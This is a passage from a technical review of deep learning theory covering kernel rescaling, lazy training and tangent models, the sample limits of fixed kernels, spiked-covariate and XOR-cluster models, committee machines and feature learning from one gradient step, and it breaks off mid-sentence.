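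For n = k, zero temperature and one output, the rescaling theory still gives an overall factor of √(s/k) on the kernel K, or about 0.03 for k = 1,000 and s = 1. This factor leaves the mean prediction unchanged but reduces the variance to about 3% of its value under the usual scaling. The smaller variance fits the finding of Baglioni, Keup and colleagues that, in their theory, mean-field networks generalise better mainly because their predictions vary less.

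Other theorists expect more than that, because if the output weights stay small, the hidden units have to line up with the labels to produce large enough outputs. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) describes how each layer's kernel adapts to the data. In its three-layer example, scaling down only the output strengthened the adaptation in every layer. Such theories usually track whole n × n kernel matrices, so they are much harder to solve than an equation for one number.

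The review *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two approaches and cites a formulation by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which both can lead to the same equations for the predictor. It also notes that rescaling appears to be exact for independent random inputs under the usual scaling. Under mean-field scaling, however, the number of samples a finite network needs can grow more slowly with d than the number a fixed kernel needs. Rescaling the kernel by a single factor cannot account for this, because at zero temperature it leaves the kernel's mean prediction unchanged. The network could then learn only the targets that the kernel can learn from the same samples.

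The simulations of Baglioni, Keup and colleagues do not settle the matter, because they used standard image datasets with around a thousand examples. A difference in how the required n grows with d would be clearest in simulations that increase d on targets with a known hidden structure.

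## Training that barely moves the weights

The Bayesian networks of the previous section are draws from a posterior, so they have no training path. Gradient descent starts from random weights, and its result depends on them. If the network is wide enough and has the usual output scaling, its weights end up very close to their starting values. In this lazy regime, the network's outputs nearly match those of its tangent model, which is linear in the weights but not in the input.

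### Expanding the network around its starting weights

Let f(θ) be the list of the network's outputs on the n training inputs when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of these outputs at θ₀. Then

f(θ) = f(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀) + e(θ).

The first two terms are the tangent model, and e(θ) contains everything of second and higher order. If the gradients change by at most L per unit of distance the weights move, the length of e(θ) is at most L|θ − θ₀|².

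Now let r = y − f(θ₀) be the errors before training, and let σ be the smallest singular value of J, which measures how strongly the weights control the outputs in the direction where their control is weakest. The tangent model can fit every label by moving the weights a distance of at most |r|/σ. Over that distance, the second-order term is at most L|r|²/σ². Misiakiewicz and Montanari use this to show that the full network also has a solution close to its starting point, provided that the second-order term is small compared with the errors it has to correct. This requires

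L|r|/σ² ≪ 1.

Bartlett and colleagues proved a version for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the ratio is below 1/4, the training error falls to zero exponentially fast, and the weights stay within 2|r|/σ of their starting point. They also bounded the gap between the trained network and the trained tangent model on new inputs.

### Why each weight moves so little

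In the running example, with d = k = 1,000, a unit change in the first-layer weight W_ij changes the output by aᵢφ′(zᵢ)xⱼ/√(kd), where zᵢ is the sum that reaches unit i. This is typically about 0.001. Gradient descent moves all million weights at once, each in proportion to its own gradient. To raise the output at one training input by 1, it only has to move each weight by about 0.001, because a million contributions of 0.001 × 0.001 add up to 1. Fitting a thousand examples takes a thousand such adjustments. They are nearly orthogonal, so their squares add, and each weight moves by about

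√(n/(kd)) = √(1,000/1,000,000) ≈ 0.03.

Since the weights start with a typical size of 1, this is a change of about 3%.

The weighted sum entering each hidden unit also changes by about 0.03. Gradient descent coordinates these changes, so the 1,000 units together shift the output by about 1,000 × 0.03/√1,000 ≈ 1, which is enough to fit a label. But the activation function is nearly linear over a change of 0.03. The second-order error of one unit is about 0.03²/2 ≈ 0.0005, and even if all 1,000 errors had the same sign, the output would be off by only about 0.016. In general, this estimate of the output error is n/(2d√k), so it shrinks as the network gets wider. With 100,000 samples it is about 1.6, which is larger than the outputs. The estimate is rough because it assumes the movement spreads evenly over the units.

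### How wide the network has to be

Bartlett and colleagues worked out the ratio L|r|/σ² for a shallow network with Gaussian inputs, a trained first layer and output weights fixed at +1 or −1. If each unit's weight vector starts with length one and n is at least d, then |r| is of order √n, σ of order √d and L of order √(nd/k). The ratio is therefore of order n/√(kd), and it is small only if

kd ≫ n².

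The number of weights must far exceed the square of the number of samples. In the running example, this means far fewer than 1,000 samples. The theorem also assumes n ≥ d, so taken literally it covers no sample size for this network. For n ≥ d, the condition on the number of weights implies k ≫ n, the same kind of restriction as in the 2023 theorem of Camilli and colleagues. The bound on the gap between the network and its tangent model vanishes only under the stronger condition k ≫ n⁵/d⁴. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 samples, that means far more than 100 million hidden units. Bartlett and colleagues do not expect this stronger condition to be tight.

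The theorem also requires the activation function to have bounded first and second derivatives and low-order Hermite coefficients that are all nonzero. The Hermite condition rules out every odd function, but the theorem of Camilli and colleagues applies only to odd functions, so no activation function satisfies the requirements of both theorems.

The theorem requires a much stronger condition than the rough estimate above. Its proof uses a worst-case bound on the network's curvature, which allows for weight changes concentrated on a few hidden units. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent on a wide network would produce such changes. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, which studies the tangent model itself, call the stronger condition a likely artifact of the proof and expect later work to improve it.

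### Multiplying the output by a large constant

A network of moderate width can also train lazily if its output is multiplied by a large constant α. The weights then need to move only 1/α as far to produce the same change in the output. The first-order effect of this movement stays of order α × 1/α = 1, while the second-order effect shrinks as α × 1/α² = 1/α. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) proves this for essentially any differentiable model, whether or not it has more weights than samples. Over any fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order 1/α, and the outputs of the model and its linearisation differ by at most a constant times 1/α.

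The argument holds only if the output is zero at the start, because otherwise α multiplies the initial errors too. A standard trick is to create the hidden units in pairs with identical first-layer weights and opposite output weights, so their contributions cancel until training separates the two units.

For a shallow network that starts this way, Bartlett and colleagues' result requires only kd ≫ n log n and an α much larger than n/√(kd). Leaving out constants, their bound on the gap for 10,000 samples in the running example is 10/α + 316/α², which is about 0.01 at α = 1,000.

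### From the tangent model to its infinite-width limit

Another set of conditions concerns only the tangent model. Theorists want to know when it performs like the kernel method that it becomes at infinite width. Montanari and Zhong proved that the two have nearly the same test error as soon as

kd ≫ n, up to powers of log(kd).

The gap shrinks like √(n/(kd)), again up to logarithms. The result covers inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere and any target function with finite variance, but excludes sample sizes too close to d², d³ and so on. Under the same condition, the tangent model can fit arbitrary labels, including pure noise.

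The logarithmic factors matter at ordinary network sizes. With a million weights, one power of log(kd) lowers the limit on n from one million to about 72,000, and two powers lower it to about 5,200. In simulations with d = 20 and ReLU units, however, the training error dropped sharply to zero once kd exceeded n, with no visible logarithmic gap. The test error was very large near kd = n, then fell quickly to the infinite-width kernel's value as kd grew.

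The table lists the conditions from strictest to loosest, with the sample sizes they allow when d = k = 1,000 and all unknown constants are set to 1.

| Models that the theorem compares | Condition | Samples, well below |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network and tangent model, usual output scale | kd ≫ n² | 1,000 |
| Trained network and tangent model, large output scale | kd ≫ n log n | 88,000 |
| Tangent model and infinite-width kernel | kd ≫ n, up to logarithms | 1,000,000 |

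Between the top and bottom rows, the theory describes the tangent model accurately but does not guarantee that a network with the usual scale follows it.

When n lies between d and d², Montanari and Zhong can simplify the tangent model further. Its error is then that of ridge regression on the raw inputs with the penalty

γ = (λ + Var φ′(z))/ρ²,

where λ is the penalty on the tangent model's coefficients and ρ is the average slope of φ, as before. The variance of the slope acts as a built-in penalty, so the tangent model can fit every training label exactly and still behave like a regularised linear regression. In one simulation with d = 500 and up to 4,000 samples, the two error curves matched closely. Montanari and Zhong also trained an actual shallow network on the same linear target, from a specially chosen starting point, and its test error agreed with both.

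Lazy training turns the network into a linear model, but the model's built-in penalty may not be the best one. For the sine network, the penalty is about 26 when λ = 0, while the best penalty for data from a sine teacher without label noise is 5.8. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 samples, the formula predicts an error of about 0.470 for lazy training and 0.455 for the best linear model.

### What fixed features can learn

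Because the tangent model's features never change, they limit what it can learn from a given number of samples. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved how large this limit is for isotropic inputs, which spread equally in all directions. They considered kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network, with any number of layers, is of this type. If n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), where ℓ is a whole number, then

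- no such kernel method does better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ;
- kernel ridge regression achieves that error.

With d = 1,000, a lazy network therefore learns the linear part of its target from a few thousand samples, the quadratic part from several million, and the cubic part from several billion. The network in the running example has kd = d² weights, so when the sample size is well below the number of weights, the tangent model ends up linear in the input as well as in the weights.

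For a random sine teacher, the lazy student at first does as well as the best possible student, because both stay at the linear model's error. The best possible student improves on that error at about two million samples, when it recovers the teacher's weights. The lazy student cannot recover them, and because the sine function has no quadratic part, it stays at the linear model's error until n is of order d³, or a billion samples.

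Finite width also limits what a tangent model can fit, even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a tangent model of width k, with k well above d and well below d², can fit polynomials only up to degree two. In their simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, it did no better than a constant guess on the cubic target Σ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ). Shallow networks whose first-layer weights pointed along the coordinate axes fitted the same target far better. The researchers chose those directions using their knowledge of the target, so the experiment shows that good weights exist but not that gradient descent finds them.

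The limit on degree assumes isotropic inputs. When the data vary mostly along a few directions, as photographs do, the number of those directions matters more than d.

### How training stops being lazy

Training becomes less lazy as the output scale α shrinks. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that the first-layer weights move by at most about √(n/(kd))/α relative to their starting size. Lowering α makes this movement large at any width, even when the network has far more weights than samples.

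Mean-field scaling uses a factor of 1/k instead of 1/√k, which amounts to α = 1/√k. The gradient of each weight in the running example then falls from about 0.001 to about 0.00003. Raising one output by 1 requires moving every weight by 0.03, and fitting a thousand examples requires moving each weight by about 1, which is as large as the weights. The estimate is now √(n/d), which does not depend on the width. For n ≥ d, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the relative movement stays between constant multiples of √(d/n) and √(n/d) as k goes to infinity, so it does not vanish. Chizat and colleagues found that any scaling factor that shrinks more slowly than 1/k leads to lazy training at large width, so 1/k is the critical case.

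Large initial weights have the effect of a large α, because multiplying all the weights of a shallow ReLU network by a constant c multiplies its output by c². Chizat and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labelled by a teacher with three units. As they increased the initial weights, the test error rose and then levelled off at exactly the error of the linearised model. Stopping training early did not remove the disadvantage of large initial weights. With very small initial weights, the hidden units turned towards the teacher's three directions. Trained networks beat kernel methods most clearly on targets like this teacher.

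The two layers can also start at different scales. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites recent results in which networks range continuously from lazy training to feature learning, depending on the absolute and relative sizes of the layers' initial weights. According to the overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a network of fixed, finite width can train in either way depending only on its output scale.

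The theorems assume a learning rate that is small or infinitely small, and a single large step can change the first layer substantially. The learning rate also has to fit the output scale. Mean-field gradients are so small that training has to run k times longer, or with steps k times larger, to change the network's output by a fixed amount, and by then the weights have moved a long way.

### The start of training

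Chizat and colleagues note that even when a network will not train lazily, its optimisation path stays close to that of its tangent model at the beginning, because the second-order term grows from zero. In high dimension, the tangent model learns the linear part of the target first. For isotropic inputs, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the kernel matrix's eigenvalues as d of order n/d, about d²/2 of order n/d², and so on down to a large group of order 1. Under gradient flow, the training error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s shrinks like exp(−st/n), so it shrinks faster when s is larger.

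With d = 1,000 and 10,000 samples, the eigenvalues for the linear part are of order 10 and the rest are of order 1. The network therefore fits the linear part about ten times faster than everything else, and about a hundred times faster with 100,000 samples. Wei Hu, Lechao Xiao and colleagues proved in 2020 that, early in training on well-behaved high-dimensional inputs, a wide shallow network closely follows a linear model of the inputs. The match can end later, when the network begins to fit the nonlinear part of the target or its weights have moved too far.

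### How far trained networks depart from their tangent models

Chizat and colleagues made one of the earliest direct comparisons, using two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR10 images. They widened the networks by a factor of seven or eight and linearised each one by setting α to 10⁷. They checked that nearly every ReLU unit was active on the same inputs before and after training.

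| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Standard training beat the linearised networks by 28 and 34 percentage points. But those networks also failed to fit their training data, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues trace this to badly conditioned features, which make gradient descent extremely slow in some directions. They cite another linearised convolutional network, whose design avoids the problem, that reached 77.4%, and fixed-feature methods that reached 82% and 84%. Part of the gap therefore comes from slow optimisation rather than a limit of linear models.

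The loss function also affects how long a network stays near its tangent model. With the squared error, training can stop once the outputs equal the labels. The cross-entropy loss, the standard choice for classification, keeps falling as the outputs grow, so gradient descent keeps moving the weights. In the fully connected networks tested in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025), the tangent kernel at the start of training became more stable as the width rose from 200 to 2,000. But during training with cross-entropy, the kernel of the width-2,000 network moved further and further from its initial value.

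A penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values removes the problem. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves that, with such a penalty and any suitable convex loss, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most a constant times (log k)^c/√k. With high probability over the starting weights, the bound holds at all training times and for all inputs in the domain. However, the result lets the width go to infinity with the dataset fixed, so it does not determine how many samples a network of a given width can fit lazily.

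A network and its linearisation can make different predictions even when their weights barely move. In an experiment in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), the two started from the same weights and trained with the same random noise in their updates. The cosine distance between their weight vectors, which is zero for vectors that point in the same direction, stayed around 10⁻⁶ in every noisy run, but with enough noise the network reached a lower loss than its linearisation. The small distance is weaker evidence of similar training than it looks, because both started from the same weights. If each weight vector had moved by 0.1% of its length in unrelated directions, the cosine distance would still be about 10⁻⁶. With many weights, differences of this size can add up to a noticeable change in the output.

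Conversely, networks can have similar errors even though their hidden layers behave differently. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports on shallow networks trained to classify points from Gaussian clusters, with a scale factor that acts as an effective learning rate. Across five values of this factor, from 1 to 16, training went from nearly lazy to strong feature learning. Throughout training, test accuracy was almost the same at all five settings, but a measure of how well the hidden layer separates the classes ranked them correctly. For data this simple, accuracy does not show whether training was lazy.

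## Targets that depend on a few directions

The degree limit on lazy training applies even when the target depends on only a few directions. With isotropic inputs and d = 1,000, a fixed kernel needs about a billion samples to learn a cubic function, even one that involves a single coordinate. A network that trains its first layer could instead align its hidden units with that coordinate.

By 2020 the evidence on whether this matters in practice seemed to conflict. Kernels derived from networks came close to the networks' accuracy on several image datasets, but theorists had constructed targets that networks learn easily and such kernels cannot. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, proposed a model that accounts for both findings.

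### The spiked covariates model

The label is a function of the input's coordinates along d₀ signal directions, plus noise, where d₀ is much smaller than the input dimension d. The input has variance r² along each signal direction and variance 1 along every other direction, with r² at least 1. The learner does not know which directions carry the signal.

Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the degree limit still holds for kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs, but with d replaced by an effective dimension,

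d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Learning the part of degree ℓ therefore takes about d_eff^ℓ samples, up to a logarithmic factor.

Roughly, the formula holds because the inner product sums contributions from all directions, so each signal direction matters only in proportion to its share of the total variance. This total is d₀r² + (d − d₀), and dividing it by r² gives about d₀ + d/r², which agrees with d_eff up to a factor of two. When the inputs are isotropic, each direction's share is 1/d, which gives the usual limit.

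Take d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Variance ratio r² | Signal share of total variance | d_eff | Kernel samples, quadratic part | Kernel samples, cubic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Ten directions in 1,000 dimensions take about 10,000 numbers to specify, and a cubic polynomial of ten variables has 286 coefficients, so a learner that can find the directions might need only about 10,000 samples. At r² = 1, the kernel needs 100 times as many samples for the quadratic part and 100,000 times as many for the cubic part. At r² = 10, it needs about the same number as the learner for the quadratic part and 100 times as many for the cubic part. At r² = 100, the kernel does as well as if it had received only the ten signal coordinates.

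The count of 10,000 is a rule of thumb, but there is a sharper result for a target made of one hidden unit. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that a network with one hidden unit learns such a target from about d log d samples, or about 6,900 for d = 1,000. With isotropic inputs, the corresponding kernel's error stays above some fixed level for every sample size polynomial in d.

### Why a fixed kernel cannot search

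*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) contains a short counting argument that applies to any kernel. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. The labels affect the weights in this sum but not the functions, so the prediction always lies in an n-dimensional space that the inputs fix in advance. Now let the target be one of N uncorrelated functions, each of variance 1. To guarantee a squared error of at most δ on every one of them, the method needs

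n ≥ (1 − δ)N.

The products xᵢxⱼ of two different coordinates are such a family. For d = 1,000 there are 499,500 of them, so a kernel method that halves the error on each needs about 250,000 samples. This holds even if the method can choose its training inputs, as long as it does so before seeing any labels. Each target depends on only two coordinates, and a single noiseless example is enough to identify them by computing all 499,500 products and checking which one equals the label. Gradient descent does not search this way, but a method that can choose its features after seeing the labels can solve the problem with very little data.

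### What trained networks achieve

To fit the cubic part of the target in the example above, at r² = 1, a random features model needs about a billion hidden units and a tangent model about a million. A network whose first-layer weights can be chosen freely needs only about 100, whatever the variance ratio. Every row of W can lie in the span of the ten signal directions, so the other 990 dimensions don't matter. The estimate for this network rests on a theorem by Ghorbani and colleagues, which proves that good weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

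Ghorbani and colleagues also simulated training, with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. Their target had quadratic, cubic and quartic parts of equal size and no linear part, so a linear function of x could do no better than a constant guess. They trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on up to 100,000 samples and compared it with kernel regression using the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network. The kernel's error was substantially larger than the network's and grew quickly as the variance ratio fell. It reached the error of the best polynomial of degree ℓ at roughly n = d_eff^ℓ, as the theorem predicts. The network's error also grew as the ratio fell, though more slowly, and they left this unexplained.

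The network had 4.2 million weights, or 42 per sample at the largest sample size. Even with so few samples relative to its weights, it learned nonlinear structure that the kernel missed.

Guarantees for gradient training came later. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a target that depends on one direction u, with inputs that vary more along one direction θ. The difficulty of such a target depends on its information exponent s, the lowest degree above zero in its Hermite expansion. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow succeeds with about d^s samples when the inputs are isotropic and s ≥ 3. If θ overlaps enough with u and the extra variance is large enough, about d³ samples suffice for any s. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance makes this number almost linear in d. These results are for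 an idealised procedure that trains the first layer to find u before training the output weights.

A strong direction can also hinder learning. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues showed that a common training method, which keeps each weight vector at length one, can fail even if θ and u coincide and the data are unlimited. The squared loss contains the term E φ(w·x)², which is the same for every w of length one when the inputs are isotropic. If one direction has extra variance, the term grows as w turns towards that direction, and this pushes w away from the target. For s = 3 and d = 1,000, the result covers extra variances up to about 30, ignoring constant factors, and the overlap between w and u stays near 1/√d throughout. Dividing w·x by its typical size, much as batch normalisation does, removes the problem.

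According to *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), exact sample thresholds for trained networks were still unknown in early 2026. The number of samples needed is therefore known more precisely for kernel methods than for trained networks.

### Noise in images

Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that photographs resemble the spiked model, with low spatial frequencies as the signal directions. Smooth, large-scale variation makes up most of an image's variance and probably also carries most of the information about its label. If so, adding noise to the high frequencies should raise the effective dimension and hurt kernels more than networks.

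They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten classes, with 784 pixels each. They converted each image to frequencies, left the low ones alone, added Gaussian noise to the high ones and converted the result back. The low frequencies they protected hold over 95% of the variation in the data. Training and test images received the same kind of noise. The competitors were

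- a shallow network with 4,096 hidden units;
- random features and tangent models with about as many trainable weights;
- the infinite-width kernels of both;
- linear and quadratic polynomials.

On clean images, every method except the linear fit had similar accuracy. As the noise grew, the accuracy of the fixed-feature methods dropped rapidly. The network's accuracy also fell, but stayed much higher than theirs. The network had about 3.2 million weights, more than 50 per training image.

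A second experiment used only the aeroplanes and cats from CIFAR10, in greyscale, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. The network was 0.6 percentage points (12 test images) more accurate than the tangent kernel on clean images, and 4.5 points (90 test images) more accurate with noise three times as large as the image. The smaller gap could easily be chance, especially since Ghorbani and colleagues chose each method's penalty by its test performance, but the larger one is hard to explain that way.

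They also did the reverse, replacing the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The strong directions stayed strong but no longer carried information about the label, so any method had to rely on weak directions. They compared networks with one and two hidden layers to their tangent kernels on Fashion-MNIST, and a small convolutional network to its kernel on CIFAR10. As they replaced more frequencies, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the networks' on both datasets.

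The experiments are consistent with the model but do not show that image labels depend on a linear projection of the pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues call their model highly stylised and expect the low-dimensional structure of real images to be nonlinear.

### When fixed features catch up

The same theory explains why kernels did so well on clean images. Once the signal directions hold about half of the total variance, a kernel can find them without help. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) gives an example with 100 coordinates whose variances decrease as a power law, and a target that is a cubic polynomial of one coordinate. When the target depended on the highest-variance coordinate and the variances fell steeply, the kernel's error approached zero at sample sizes where it had stalled for isotropic inputs. When the target depended on the lowest-variance coordinate, the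 error stalled at the same level as in the isotropic case. Uneven variances help a kernel only if the target depends on high-variance directions. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) also studies power-law inputs and finds that the effective dimension stays finite when the variances are uneven enough.

Kernels can learn nonlinear functions in the proportional regime when the inputs have enough extra variance along the direction that the target depends on. In *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2023) proved that kernel ridge regression and shallow networks can both learn a polynomial of one direction with n proportional to d, when the extra variance along that direction grows like d^β, with β below 1. The effective dimension is d^(1−β), which indicates that a kernel needs about d^((1−β)p) samples to learn a polynomial of degree p. This is at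 most d when β ≥ 1 − 1/p. For a cubic polynomial and d = 1,000, the extra variance has to be about 100.

### Four clusters

Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) studied a classification problem with the same structure in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters whose centres lie in one plane, spaced 90 degrees apart around the origin at distance 1. Opposite clusters share a label, a pattern known as XOR. Every cluster has standard deviation σ in each of the d dimensions. Both classes have the same mean, so a linear regression on the inputs finds no signal.

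Someone who knows the centres can assign each point to the nearest one. Two perpendicular lines then separate the clusters, and a point gets the wrong label if noise carries it across exactly one of them. The resulting error is

½[1 − erf(1/(2σ))²],

which is 0.16% for σ² = 0.05 and 36% for σ = 1. Refinetti and colleagues showed that a network with four ReLU units comes very close to this error over the whole range of σ, when it trains on a stream of new examples whose number is proportional to d. Extra hidden units did not lower the final error, but they made it more likely that a run would find the good solution.

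With n proportional to d and σ fixed, random features and kernels do no better than random guessing in the limit of large d. The cluster centres are so close together, compared with the total spread of the points, that a random hidden layer acts on them almost linearly. It leaves the four clusters in an XOR pattern, so the linear regression on top fails as it would on the raw inputs. Refinetti and colleagues found that fixed features need width and sample size well above σ⁴d².

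The effective dimension gives the same answer. The variance in the plane of the centres is ½ + σ² along each axis and σ² elsewhere, so for small σ the ratio r² is about 1/(2σ²) and d_eff is about 2σ²d. XOR is a quadratic target, so a kernel needs about d_eff² = 4σ⁴d² samples to learn it. With σ² = 0.05, Refinetti and colleagues' threshold σ⁴d² is 2,500 for d = 1,000, so a wide kernel would do well there. For d = 100,000 the threshold is 25 million, while the network's requirement grows only a hundredfold. Fixed features also succeed if σ shrinks or the centres move apart as d grows. When the distance between the centres grows like √d, the errors of both the kernel and the network go to zero.

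Data is not scarce in this example. In one simulation with eight hidden units and d = 1,000, the hidden weights were most closely aligned with the cluster centres after about 300,000 examples, or 37 per weight. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) also reports that networks and random features need very different sample sizes in a task where the classes differ only in statistics beyond the mean and covariance.

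### Committee machines

The committee machine is a network in which each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 and the label is the majority value. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) calculated the Bayes-optimal error for a student with the teacher's architecture when the number k of hidden units stays fixed and n is proportional to d. Their proof relies on one technical assumption that they did not prove.

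For two hidden units with Gaussian weights, the student's estimates of the two weight vectors are identical when n is below about 2.04d, so its prediction depends on x through a single weighted sum, as in a generalised linear model. Above this threshold, the two estimates separate, each aligns with one teacher unit, and the error falls quickly. The student therefore specialises at a sample size proportional to d, but the network has only 2d weights, so this is about one sample per weight.

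With many hidden units, though still far fewer than d, the transition comes at n ≈ 7.65kd. Aubin and colleagues measure the error as half the mean squared error of the predicted label, which is 0.5 for a student with no training data. Before the transition, the error levels off at about 0.28, the value for a student that has learned the sum of the teacher's weight vectors exactly and nothing else about them. The student has therefore learned only the linear part. At the transition, the error drops abruptly.

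An efficient algorithm may need more samples to reach the optimal error. Aubin and colleagues analysed approximate message passing, which updates estimates of the weights step by step. Theorists conjecture that it is the best polynomial-time method for this problem. For large k, its error stays at 0.28 beyond the transition, and it cannot reach the optimal error until n is at least of order k²d. The wide networks with random teachers behaved in much the same way.

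### Why the reduction theorem still holds

Camilli and colleagues proved their equivalence for an error averaged over random teachers. In the running example, teachers that depend mainly on a few directions are too rare to affect this average. For any fixed plane in the input space, the probability that a random row of W has at least half of its squared length in that plane is 2⁻⁴⁹⁹, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, and this would have to happen for most of the 1,000 rows. A single unit could also dominate the output if its output weight were large enough, but the probability that a given unit has half of the total squared output weight is even smaller. In a typical teacher, the strongest unit contributes about 1% of the output's variance and the ten strongest together contribute about 8%.

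Ghorbani and colleagues deliberately chose targets that depend only on a few directions, as did Refinetti and colleagues. Their inputs also differ from the theorem's isotropic Gaussian inputs, but this is not the main reason for the different outcome. Trained networks gain the most over kernels at r² = 1, where the spiked inputs are essentially isotropic.

The theorem does not cover committee machines, for another reason. Their teachers have random weights, but a teacher with two hidden units depends on two directions whatever those weights are. The theorem's bound involves the size of the smallest layer, which is two here, so the bound does not shrink as d grows.

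Comparing the number of samples with the complexity of the target, instead of the size of the student, also reconciles the theorem with the counterexamples. Suppose a student has a million weights and 10,000 samples. If the labels come from a random teacher of the same size, there is one sample for every 100 unknown numbers. If the labels depend on only two directions, about 2,000 numbers specify those directions, and there are about five samples for each number.

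## What one gradient step does to the first layer

When a target depends on a few directions, a network benefits from aligning its first layer with them. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied how much of this alignment a single gradient step can achieve. They worked in the proportional regime, where the step size determines whether the network still behaves like a linear model afterwards.

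The network is f(x) = Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x)/√k, with standard Gaussian inputs. The first-layer vectors wᵢ start with length about one and the output weights aᵢ with size about 1/√k, which is mean-field scaling. The first layer takes one gradient descent step on the squared error over n examples, while the output weights keep their starting values. Ridge regression then fits new output weights on n fresh examples. Using fresh examples makes the analysis tractable because the updated first layer does not depend on them.

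The target in the error results depends on the input x only through t = u·x, where u is a unit vector. The label is y = g(t) plus noise. The linear part of the target is g₁t, where g₁ is the average slope of g.

### The update has rank one

The step moves wᵢ by

η aᵢ · (1/n) Σ (y − f(x)) φ′(wᵢ·x) x,

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the training examples. The starting outputs are tiny, about 1/√k, so y − f(x) is almost exactly y. The slope φ′(wᵢ·x) equals its average ρ plus a fluctuation with mean zero. The average contributes

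ηρaᵢb, with b = (1/n) Σ y x.

The vector b is the same for every unit and only the multiplier aᵢ differs, so the step adds to W a rank-one matrix whose rows are all multiples of b.

The fluctuation moves each wᵢ about as far as the first term does, but in a different direction for each unit, so the contributions do not reinforce one another. Ba and colleagues proved that the most the fluctuation matrix can stretch a vector is at most of order (log n)²/√n times the most the full update can. At n = 1,000 this factor is about 1.5, so the bound is useful only for much larger networks.

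On average, b equals g₁u, the direction of the target's linear part. With finitely many samples it also contains noise, and its overlap with u (the cosine of the angle between them) tends to

g₁/√(g₁² + (d/n)E y²).

For the target erf(t/√2) without label noise, the overlap is 0.70 at n = d and 0.95 at n = 10d. For sin(2t), whose linear part is weaker, it is 0.36 at n = d and 0.77 at n = 10d. If g₁ is zero, b is pure noise.

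The change also appears in the singular values of W, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. With random starting weights, these values form a continuous band. After the step, one value separates from the band if ηρ|b| exceeds (k/d)^(1/4), and its singular vector points partly along u. Below that threshold, the top singular vector carries no information about the target. With k = d, n = 10d and erf(x/√2) as both activation and target, the learning rate must exceed about 3 for the value to separate. Simulations at d = 2,048 closely matched the predicted overlap.

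### A learning rate that does not grow with the width

If η stays constant as the network grows, each unit moves by only about η/√k. In the running example with η = 1, that is at most about 0.03, while each unit starts with length one. The update still matters because all the units move along the same line.

Two hidden units with random weights have an overlap wᵢ·wⱼ of about 1/√d, or 0.03. The step changes this overlap by about η²/k, or 0.001, so the units remain nearly orthogonal, as Gaussian equivalence requires. Ba and colleagues proved that the equivalence still holds after any number of steps of this size that does not grow with n, for odd activation functions with bounded derivatives and a target with g₁ ≠ 0. With ridge regression, the trained features then have the same error as their linear-plus-noise versions, so the test error cannot fall below the variance of the target's nonlinear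 part, which is 0.015 for erf(t/√2) and 0.427 for sin(2t).

The step still helps at every ratio of n, d and k, closing part of the performance gap between finite-width random features and ridge regression on the raw inputs. This gain disappears as k/d goes to infinity.

Simulations with d = 512, averaged over 50 runs, agreed with these predictions for a tanh network learning softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and ReLU targets. In another simulation, a ReLU network took 50 steps with η = 0.2 on a tanh target. Its error followed the Gaussian prediction in the early phase, although the theorem does not cover ReLU because ReLU is not odd.

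### A learning rate of order √k

When η is of order √k (about 32 in the running example), each unit's weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its length. The step adds ηρaᵢ(b·x) to the unit's input, a term now as large as the original input wᵢ·x.

To see what the network gains, take the units whose aᵢ is close to some given value. They all receive nearly the same added term, which is κt for some number κ when n/d is large. Their original inputs behave like independent Gaussian numbers z, so averaging their outputs removes z and leaves a smooth function of t, namely E_z φ(κt + z). Since the aᵢ start at random values, there are units for every value of κ. The best choice leaves the error

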